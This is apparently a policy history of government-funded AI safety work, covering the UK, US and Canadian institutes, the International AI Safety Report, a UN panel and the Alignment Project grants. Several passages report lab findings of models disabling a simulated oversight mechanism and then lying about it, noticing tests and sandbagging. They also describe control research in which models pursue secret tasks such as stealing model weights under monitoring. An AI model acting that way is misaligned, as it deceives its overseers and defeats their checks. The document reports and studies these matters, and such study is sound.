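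Hogarth hoped that free software would help universities, companies and governments coordinate. The experienced evaluation group METR provides some evidence that it did. METR, then called ARC Evals, was one of the taskforce's partners in 2023, and UK AISI used some of METR's tasks in the April tests. METR had its own testing platform, Vivaria, and no obligation to the British government, but it later advised people starting new projects to use the government's tool, Inspect, instead.

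Inspect probably influenced how researchers built tests more than what they tested for, because users supply their own tasks. UK AISI also borrowed most of its cyber exercises from Carnegie Mellon and New York University, and one set of harmful questions from HarmBench, a public collection by academic researchers.

Thurnherr thought sharing Inspect was an easy choice for governments, since it would help newer institutes start work sooner. She also warned that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". If every institute adopts the same methods, none may notice when a method is wrong.

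### Three ways to pay researchers

The UK AI Safety Institute's first grants funded research on systemic AI safety, which its own testers mostly did not study. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explained that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. For example, a hospital might use a well-behaved model badly, or a bank might have no plan for when a model fails. The government announced the programme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and opened it to applicants that autumn. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that funding would start at £4 million and rise to £8.5 million. Each project could receive up to £200,000.

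Applicants for the UK AI Safety Institute's grants had to study how frontier AI might expose weaknesses in society over the next two to five years, or propose and test remedies. They could choose the sector. The institute hoped to find research groups it had overlooked and to form a community around the subject, according to its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). Researchers would own the intellectual property they produced, but had to make reasonable efforts to publish their findings and had to release any software as open source. They also had to attend regular meetings and discuss unfinished work with the institute's staff.

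More than 300 teams applied. UKRI ran the review, in which more than 150 outside reviewers reduced the field to 82 and an expert panel assessed those. UK AISI then chose the 20 winners, guided by the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims. The institute voluntarily used the kind of expert review that the Haldane principle recommends, but kept the final decision inside a government department.

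The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists a varied group of winners. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London was to study how workplaces could counter AI risks. The government's Health and Safety Executive joined a project on high-hazard industries. Nick Hawes, an Oxford roboticist, worked with the philosopher Ruth Chang on how AI should handle choices in which neither option is clearly better. One strand of the programme included training union members on AI risk, a subject close to the concerns of the trade unionists who had criticised the Bletchley summit.

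Some of these people would not previously have called themselves AI safety researchers, so the programme widened the field, but how much new research it caused is less clear. For example, a Coventry University team proposed to examine synthetic data in developing self-driving vehicles, a subject engineers had good reason to study even if they had no interest in frontier AI. The institute treated the first grants as trials to help it choose subjects for larger ones.

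Canada gave an outside body more say over its research. Its government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with two streams of research, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The government directs the projects in one stream. It gave C$27 million for the other to CIFAR, a research organisation that has helped run Canada's national AI strategy since 2017. CIFAR steers this second stream, and researchers propose the projects.

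Under this arrangement ministers do not choose individual grants, but CIFAR still sets priorities. Its co-directors told Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, that its programme would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a superhuman AI might threaten humanity's survival. CIFAR made its first ten awards in June 2025. Each was worth C$100,000 for one year, enough to help support one or two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). By the end of 2025 the programme had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

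CIFAR later invited proposals led by social scientists and humanities scholars. Its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) describes CIFAR's programme as both independently led and a core part of the government's institute. Both descriptions are fair, because a Canadian academic could get government money for AI safety without a civil servant choosing the project, but only for subjects that CIFAR had decided to support.

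The American institute had much less money to give away. Federal law allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million a year on it, as the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) noted in a coalition letter to the House. For the 2025 fiscal year, NIST requested $50 million for AI, including $40.1 million for the institute. Congress had just cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, and it extended the lower budget through 2025.

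As part of a standards agency, the institute could draw on measurement specialists, but it also had to share the agency's budget. NIST's research account lost $33 million in 2024, and the agency planned to take $12.3 million of that from grants and similar awards. It cancelled the final $3.8 million for a centre at Iowa State University that develops statistical methods for forensic evidence. New AI safety grants would have competed with commitments like this one.

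NIST relied instead on a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups. To join, an organisation sent NIST a letter of interest and then signed a cooperative research agreement. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partners. The consortium therefore suited organisations that could lend experts without being paid, such as large technology companies, better than small university groups.

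### The House committee's letter about RAND

On 2 November 2023, soon after the institute was created, NIST staff told staff of the House science committee that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two organisations. They mentioned no competition or public notice, according to Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas. She said committee members became more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

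On 14 December six members of the committee wrote to Locascio. Lucas, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led the letter, which Haley Stevens, Mike Collins, Valerie Foushee and Jay Obernolte also signed. They praised NIST's work on AI and accepted that it would fund outside research, but described findings in AI safety as "often self-referential" and lacking the quality that comes from responding to expert criticism (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, 2023). They also complained that researchers disagreed about basic definitions, and that some groups kept their methods secret or offered no evidence for their claims.

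The six wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, not to abandon the subject. They wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right" and asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award the money.

The letter did not name the intended recipients. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two people with knowledge of the matter, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a technology company, who said one intended recipient was the RAND Corporation. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this, and RAND did not answer questions about it. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

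RAND was a controversial choice because of its connections. Its senior staff had contributed extensively to Biden's executive order, which gave NIST its new duties. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had helped lead the task force behind the 2016 federal AI research plan. Earlier in 2023, Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy is associated with effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics thought these connections would lead NIST to neglect harms that AI was already causing.

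A NIST spokesperson said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The agency promised to work openly and maintain its scientific independence, but would not say whether its staff had told the committee about RAND. Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a report in the newsletter AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked the public for advice on how to evaluate AI models, though it was unclear whether the letter had prompted this.

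The committee was right about the process. NSF had also taken Open Philanthropy's money that year, but it had held an open competition. An agency that picks a recipient privately cannot show that it considered better proposals, and the recipient's connections then attract more suspicion. NIST did have a reason to hurry, because the executive order had given it a long list of tasks and few organisations had relevant experience.

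The criticism of the research was less conclusive. A frontier model can be out of date before peer review is finished, and UK AISI published its May 2024 results before its outside review panel was ready. Researchers disagreed about definitions and measures, but this disagreement was also a reason for a measurement agency to fund work on them.

In September 2024 NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on AI measurement. The money came through an existing grant programme and supported a different part of NIST from the safety institute, but the planned research was close to the institute's interests. According to the federal award record in HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, the researchers would develop attacks for testing new language models, better measures of how well models resist attack, and richer definitions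 of alignment.

### The international network

The institutes also began to work together. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, standards and research, and Britain announced a partnership with Canada the following month. In November the American government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network had members from nine countries and the European Union.

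They chose synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI systems generate, as their first joint research subject. They wanted researchers to find out how well labels and watermarks withstand tampering, develop better ways to trace where content came from, and stop models from producing harmful material. Governments and private foundations pledged more than $11 million for this research, about as much as Britain alone planned to spend on Systemic Safety Grants.

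Members also committed to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr's analysis helps explain the qualification. She recommended that Britain and the United States share testing standards and software by default, but decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because criminals could use some of them to extract dangerous information from models. She advised against circulating results from unreleased models, which could reveal commercial secrets and lose the companies' trust. Synthetic content was easier for ten governments to study together than biological weapons or cyber attacks, where they often had the most reason to withhold the most useful findings.

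## The scientific reports that governments commissioned jointly, 2023 to 2026

While Britain and the United States were setting up institutes to test particular models, governments also wanted a common account of what scientists already knew about the risks of advanced AI. In November 2023, the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a review of published research. The resulting International AI Safety Report was published in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

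In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), ministers announced that the writers, who run no experiments, would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and "identify areas of research priority".

### Who controlled the text

As the summit's host, Britain commissioned the report and chose Yoshua Bengio, who was already an adviser to its Frontier AI Taskforce, as chair. When it announced his appointment, the government mentioned his Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, but did not mention a competition or other candidates.

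The other countries welcomed the project, according to the UK government's summary of the summit, but DSIT appointed Bengio. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio wrote that his mandate came from a resolution by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. These governments and organizations gave the project political backing, but it relied on British officials to run it.

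The UK government published the rules in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They gave Bengio final authority over the report's scope, writers, content and wording. He appointed the writing group and a second group of senior advisers. Governments took part through an Expert Advisory Panel, with one member nominated by each of the 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also had a nominee by the first full edition.

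UK AISI hosted the secretariat, which also included staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The secretariat arranged the recruitment of writers, collected the panel's comments and coordinated the resulting edits. It also advised Bengio on whom to appoint and how to suit the text to policymakers.

The panel had to meet at least twice for each edition and could comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat sought agreement among its members. If they failed, Bengio decided, and no government could veto any of the text. Members who still disagreed after seeing a near-final version could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

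The writers also had to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. For example, they could explain that tests before release miss some dangers, but could not advise governments to make such tests compulsory.

Several governments nominated their science advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* panel. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, represented Britain in 2024, and Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser, had replaced her by January 2025. Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members also includes Gill Jolly, chief science adviser at New Zealand's business ministry.

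Other members had different jobs. Italy nominated a lawyer, Andrea Monti, and the United States nominated a Department of Commerce official, Saif Khan. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the country's research funding agency, described himself as a conduit to Irish AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025). So a nominee could represent a country's researchers without being an AI specialist. The members were also supposed to promote the findings at home.

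### The interim report and the first full edition

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, which took about six months. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) divided the risks into three groups. The first was malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and help with dangerous biology. The second was malfunctions, including biased decisions and the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. The third was the effects of widespread use on jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment, along with the world's dependence on a few companies and countries. The report covered a much wider range of risks than UK AISI was testing for.

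The contributors disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They also disagreed about the chances of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, often because they differed on what they expected society to do to prevent them.

Only Seoighe recorded a formal dissent. He thought the tone was too negative and feared policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and considered the lack of discussion of human rights assessments a significant omission.

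Bengio acknowledged that the report, written in haste, omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. He had excluded companies from commenting to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. The outside organisations that the secretariat thanked for comments were all British, and one was UK AISI itself.

The first full edition had 96 contributors and a wider group of reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company Zhipu and civil society groups from several countries. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the three groups of risks and added a discussion of models that developers let anyone download. Researchers can study such models more easily, but a developer cannot recall one after finding that criminals can misuse it.

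Almost all the experts agreed that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control. They disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The contributors noted modest evidence from research that AI systems were progressing towards the abilities they would need to escape control, including evading oversight.

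They were closer to agreement on what to study. They named several questions on which researchers broadly agreed that progress would help:

- how quickly AI will improve, and how to measure this
- what level of risk should trigger precautions
- how policymakers can get information relevant to public safety
- how to assess the risks of developing and releasing a model
- how models work internally
- how to design AI that behaves reliably

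The list of questions covers most of the field. A funder could use it to justify a programme on evaluation or interpretability, but it would be little help in choosing between them, because the contributors did not rank the questions or estimate the cost of answering them.

### Updates and a narrower second edition

The writers finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, which did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Before publication in January, Bengio added a note saying that the results might affect the report's assessments of several risks, and that AI researchers would urgently need to study their safety implications in the coming weeks and months.

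The next edition was a year away, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in between, which let the team report a major change without revising every chapter. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *International AI Safety Report*.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. It narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and added a section on human autonomy, which covered emotional dependence on chatbots and the loss of skills that people hand over to AI.

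Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave two reasons for narrowing the scope: policymakers most needed a careful review where scientific understanding was most limited, and other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, were to consider AI's broader effects. The first reason is persuasive for a subject like loss of control, but evidence on how AI affects privacy was also incomplete. The narrower scope also took the report further from Seoighe's request for more on human rights, and revived the dispute at Bletchley over which harms governments should discuss.

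In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report mostly described loss of control as a hypothetical scenario. A year later, it cited laboratory experiments in which models, told to achieve a goal at all costs, disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Some models also mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model that behaves differently when tested may hide a dangerous ability from evaluators.

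Bengio and colleagues still judged, from evidence predating December 2025, that existing systems could not operate independently for long enough to escape control. They wanted more detailed accounts of how a loss of control might happen. They also reported that nobody could say at what point a model became dangerous enough to need mandatory precautions.

Economists' disagreement about AI's effect on jobs had become partly about measurement. Studies in Denmark and the United States had found no relationship between AI and overall employment, while other studies had found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists still disagreed about whether future systems would perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Bengio and colleagues asked for better data on which firms and occupations were using AI, because many studies estimated which jobs AI could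 affect instead of recording whether workers used it.

They also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. In one example, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests.

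### Whether funders took up the gaps

The January 2025 edition included the question of how AI models work internally. Eight months later, interpretability, the study of those workings, appeared among the White House's research priorities. The American government had a representative on Bengio's panel, so its officials could easily have read the report. However, the 2016 federal research plan and NSF's 2023 safety programme had already covered the subject, so the White House had reasons to choose it before the report came out. The White House dropped the priority a year later.

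As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered interpretability methods too unreliable to explain why a model had produced a particular answer. They reported that the methods still depended on major simplifying assumptions and could mislead people who used them incorrectly.

The second gap concerned societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals can keep offline copies of their records in case of a cyber attack, and companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most such measures would work against harms from AI. They listed UK AISI's Systemic Safety Grants among recent efforts to fund resilience work.

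The report probably did not lead to those grants, because the UK AI Security Institute announced the programme in May 2024, a few days after publishing the interim report and well before the 2026 edition identified the gap. The same institute hosted the report's secretariat and ran the grants, so its staff may have brought the same ideas to both. Private donors were also interested in resilience. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for it, and the OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion to causes that included technical work on resilience.

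So funders had begun to act on both subjects before Bengio and his writers identified them as gaps. The report had a more direct influence on another list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus of 2025, which built on the January edition. It is easier to show that a review helped researchers describe their field than that it led anyone to fund new work.

### The climate panel's procedure

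The UK government modelled the report's principles partly on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. Both assess published research without recommending policies. They differ mainly in how much control governments have over them.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for an IPCC assessment, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects them. Experts and then governments comment on successive drafts. Finally, government delegates meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so a few countries can hold up a sentence for hours. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole.

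Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to them. But it is slow, and delegates may insist on vaguer wording where a finding is politically inconvenient. A full cycle of IPCC assessments usually takes five to seven years, and an AI review that took that long would describe models that almost nobody still used.

Under Bengio's procedure, by contrast, the writers could finish the interim report in six months and publish a finding that some governments disliked. But governments had less reason to feel bound by the text. Ministers from several countries welcomed the report in a foreword, which did not commit them to any particular conclusion.

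The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend a UN panel's report by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final text but could approve it by the same majority. This would prevent one government from blocking publication and might still win political support. But a large enough group of governments could rewrite a finding that the scientists considered correct. IPCC authors are better protected against this.

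### The United Nations panel

According to draft terms from the UN (2025), the General Assembly decided in September 2024 to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. It settled the arrangements in August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve in a personal capacity, whereas the members of Bengio's advisory panel represent the governments that nominated them.

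The UN panel must review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and summarize it each year without prescribing policy. Governments then discuss its findings at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Digital Compact does not apply to the military domain, which could make it awkward for the panel to cover in depth some of the subjects in Bengio's report, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or hacking by states.

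The two bodies overlap most on risks from general-purpose AI, which both can review. Bengio and colleagues reduced the overlap by leaving some broader social effects to others, and the UN has a nominee on their advisory panel. The UN's greatest advantage is its membership, since nearly every country belongs to the General Assembly. Bengio's panel grew out of the list of countries invited to a British summit, and its only members from sub-Saharan Africa were the three nominated by Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

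Funding may be a bigger problem for the UN. In a July 2025 draft, the UN (2025) asked the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources. It also invited contributions from governments, companies and foundations, and promised to make those contributions public. Outsiders could then see whether an AI company was helping to pay for the panel, but the conflict of interest would remain.

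### Independence and speed

Britain's role is an obvious reason to question the report's independence. DSIT commissioned it, UK AISI hosted the secretariat, and the British state owned the copyright. Bengio also sat on the institute's advisory board in 2024, and the 2026 edition cites the institute's tests. The institute benefits when governments take frontier risks seriously, and it helped produce the review of those risks.

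Bengio replied in both the interim and first full editions that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The rules support his claim, since officials could advise on the text but he decided its contents. The institute's involvement does not show that anyone changed a finding for Britain's benefit. Britain had more influence at the start, when it chose frontier AI as the review's subject and Bengio as its chair.

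A permanent international secretariat would answer part of the objection. The UK AI Safety Institute said on its page for the first full edition that Britain would provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home. The secretariat was still at the institute in February 2026, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on international negotiations.

The power to choose the writers also matters. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk before he became chair, and a chair with different views might have chosen different people. But he also appointed people who disagreed with him. His senior advisers included the sceptic Arvind Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extreme risks. Sayash Kapoor, who often writes with Narayanan, helped write both full editions.

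Company influence is harder to manage because companies have done much of the important research and often have the only data on how people use their models. Excluding them from the interim report protected it from lobbying but removed reviewers who could have corrected mistakes. Bengio later let companies comment, but the writers still decided what to change. The reference lists also mark sources that AI companies published, and preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. This lets readers see how far a conclusion rests on companies' accounts of their own products.

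The writers could use research that had not been peer reviewed if they considered it high quality. This exposed them to mistakes that journal reviewers might have caught, but waiting for journals would have been worse for many questions about frontier models, as the episode with o3 showed. The secretariat partly compensated by sending drafts to outside specialists, who could not check every experiment the drafts summarized.

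### The United States withholds its support

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition. In July 2025 the British government's list still included an American, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The panel for the 2026 edition has no American, and the number of countries that nominated members fell from 30 to 29. According to Bengio, the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version.

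The Department of Commerce did not explain the decision when a journalist asked. American officials may have objected to the findings or wanted to avoid another international commitment. The administration had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

American delegates could only withhold their government's name from Bengio's report, whereas the IPCC's rules would have let them hold up the summary until they obtained different wording. The text stayed as written, and American researchers still took part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and academics from Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped to write it.

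The withdrawal probably did more harm to the report's use inside the American government. Panel members were supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and for the 2026 edition no American official had that job.

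## Britain's research agenda and the Alignment Project, 2025 to 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which ran the secretariat for Bengio's report, became the AI Security Institute soon after the report's first full edition came out. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In May the institute published a research agenda, and in July it began offering funding to researchers around the world to work on part of it.

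### From Safety to Security

Kyle (2025) explained the name ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, including openly released ones.

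The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle left bias to other DSIT programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. Loss of control stayed in the remit. Kyle cited Bengio's report as a reason to study whether danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

Ministers presented the new name as a more accurate label for the same work. In a written statement on the UK Parliament's website, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle called security risks the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made the same point. But The Independent recalled that Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers.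 The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

The change affected the institute's promises more than its testing, since its first published results, in May 2024, had not covered bias. The new remit still mattered to academics, because those who studied discriminatory algorithms now had little reason to apply to the institute for funding.

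### The agenda of May 2025

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's research on risks into six areas.

| Risk area | What the institute wanted to know | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much AI could help someone attack computer systems | More than 80 automated tests, and sessions in which experts push a model to its limits |
| Dual-use science | How people could misuse models that are good at science | Details withheld |
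| Criminal misuse | Which crimes AI makes easier than an internet search does | Requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, sent to many models |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models could escape or undermine human control | 50 tasks related to a model copying itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | What goes wrong as people and businesses come to rely on AI | Planned interviews, case studies and data on how organisations use AI |
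| Human influence | Whether AI can manipulate or deceive people | A game in which players try to work out whether another player is lying |

The institute began work on societal resilience in 2025, the same year that Kyle removed bias from its agenda. The new work covered subjects such as changes in the labour market and over-reliance on AI.

Two other teams worked on measurement. One checked the quality of evaluations, including the institute's own. The other looked for ways to get the best performance out of a model, because evaluators who use a model clumsily will underestimate what a skilled criminal could do with it.

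The institute also planned research on three kinds of solution: safeguards, control and alignment. Its staff tested safeguards by attacking them, and had tried to break early versions of a filter that Anthropic built to block dangerous requests.

Control researchers assume that a model may try to do harm and look for ways to stop it, such as having a second model monitor it or limiting what it can access. The institute had built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that resemble an AI company's systems. Researchers give a model a legitimate task along with a secret one, such as stealing the company's model, and see whether the monitoring catches the attempt.

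The institute's alignment researchers concentrated on honesty, since a dishonest system could hide its other faults. Their main approach was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. They hoped the honest side would win even when the person could not have answered the question alone. One obstacle is that a dishonest system can quickly make an argument with a hidden flaw that an honest one would need exponentially longer to find.

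The alignment team wanted to prove that a system will be honest if its training has converged, or settled on a stable result. Such a proof is useful only with evidence that training does converge, so the team planned experiments as well as theory.

The institute published the agenda under its own name and listed no individual authors. The agenda gave priority to risks that could cause severe, widespread harm or threaten national security, and to solutions that a government body was well placed to provide. The institute expected to revise the list of risks after hearing from governments, security agencies and others. Its scientists probably had more influence over the technical plans. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and his colleagues had proposed the safety method known as debate in 2018.

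### A list of questions for outsiders

The agenda included plans to attract outside researchers with grants and published lists of problems. The institute had already opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 for AI security research. The Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July, offered larger grants for a narrower subject.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt to, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions. These correspond to control and alignment in the institute's agenda.

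Under these two headings the institute published a long list of questions, arranged by academic discipline so that economists, for example, could easily find the ones in their field. One question was whether a person who knows that an AI system is trying to deceive them could make its messages more informative by setting rules, such as rules about the form the messages take.

In an introduction on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, Alignment Project staff wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. They acknowledged that the list was most detailed where their teams and collaborators had worked, which was why so many of the alignment questions concerned debate and related methods. Applicants could propose projects outside the list, and the staff pointed them to similar lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood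 Research.

### Grants and selection

The Alignment Project offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, and possibly more (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). Researchers could also request computing power, for which the Alignment Project had up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Companies could apply for venture capital in exchange for shares. Most projects were to last six months to two years (UK AISI, *How to apply*).

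Applicants first submitted a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution. Institute staff known as research sponsors judged whether the project was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

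Keeping sponsors off the panel stopped them from judging proposals they had helped to write, but it did not guarantee that the panel was independent of the institute. UKRI had run the review for the earlier Systemic Safety Grants.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60, which was nearly 60% of the shortlist and about 7.5% of all applications. The sponsors therefore eliminated far more proposals by reading the short outlines than the panel did, and the published timetable gave them one week to read them.

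The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Total funding was £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Some grants were much smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) described four Canadian projects that would each receive C$165,000, or roughly £90,000, for one year, with a possible second year.

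CIFAR funded the Canadian projects through its own programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so they belonged to both countries' efforts. The Alignment Project's original backers included UKRI, ARIA, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By the time the British institute announced the awards, OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute had joined, and the budget had grown from £15 million to £27 million.

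### What the winners proposed

The winning projects match the published questions most closely in economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give people with private information a reason to behave as the designer wants.

Bergemann and Morris published a first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, in September 2026 with Andrew Koh, who lists posts at Columbia and Google DeepMind. They consider AI systems whose goals and abilities the user does not know. They assume that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one, because it cannot complete a task that is beyond it. A designer must therefore deter strong systems from posing as weak ones, but does not need to deter weak systems from posing as strong ones.

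They derived a revelation principle from this assumption. Broadly, anything a designer could achieve with more complicated rules, they could also achieve with rules that give the system an incentive to report honestly and follow instructions. They applied the theory to sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging was also one of the main concerns of UK AISI's own evaluators.

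Two other economists, Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University, won a grant for a related proposal to study how to design interactions between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

The institute had not mentioned physics in its agenda, but physicists also won grants. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many combinations of numbers can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for larger tests of the optimiser, including whether it can be used to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

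LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, received funding for its Scientist AI system. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information. This design partly resembles debate, the method that the institute's list covered in most detail.

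Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, proposed to estimate the chance of failures so rare that ordinary testing would probably never reveal one. John Duchi's team at Stanford planned to study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to the university. In a more experimental project, researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, would study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

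### How much of the work was new

The Alignment Project was large for its field. It started with about $20 million. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Alignment Project's money could bring many people into the field or pay existing researchers for work they would have done anyway.

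The economists are the best evidence that the Alignment Project brought in researchers from outside the field. Bergemann and Morris built their reputations studying human markets and institutions, and Bergemann and colleagues credited the grant for financial support. By October 2026 their framework had prompted further work. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends it to AI agents that act repeatedly, whose reports and actions affect how tightly people control them later.

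However, the same paper traces economists' interest in alignment back to at least 2019, when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated it as a problem of incomplete contracts, so some economists would have moved into the field without British money.

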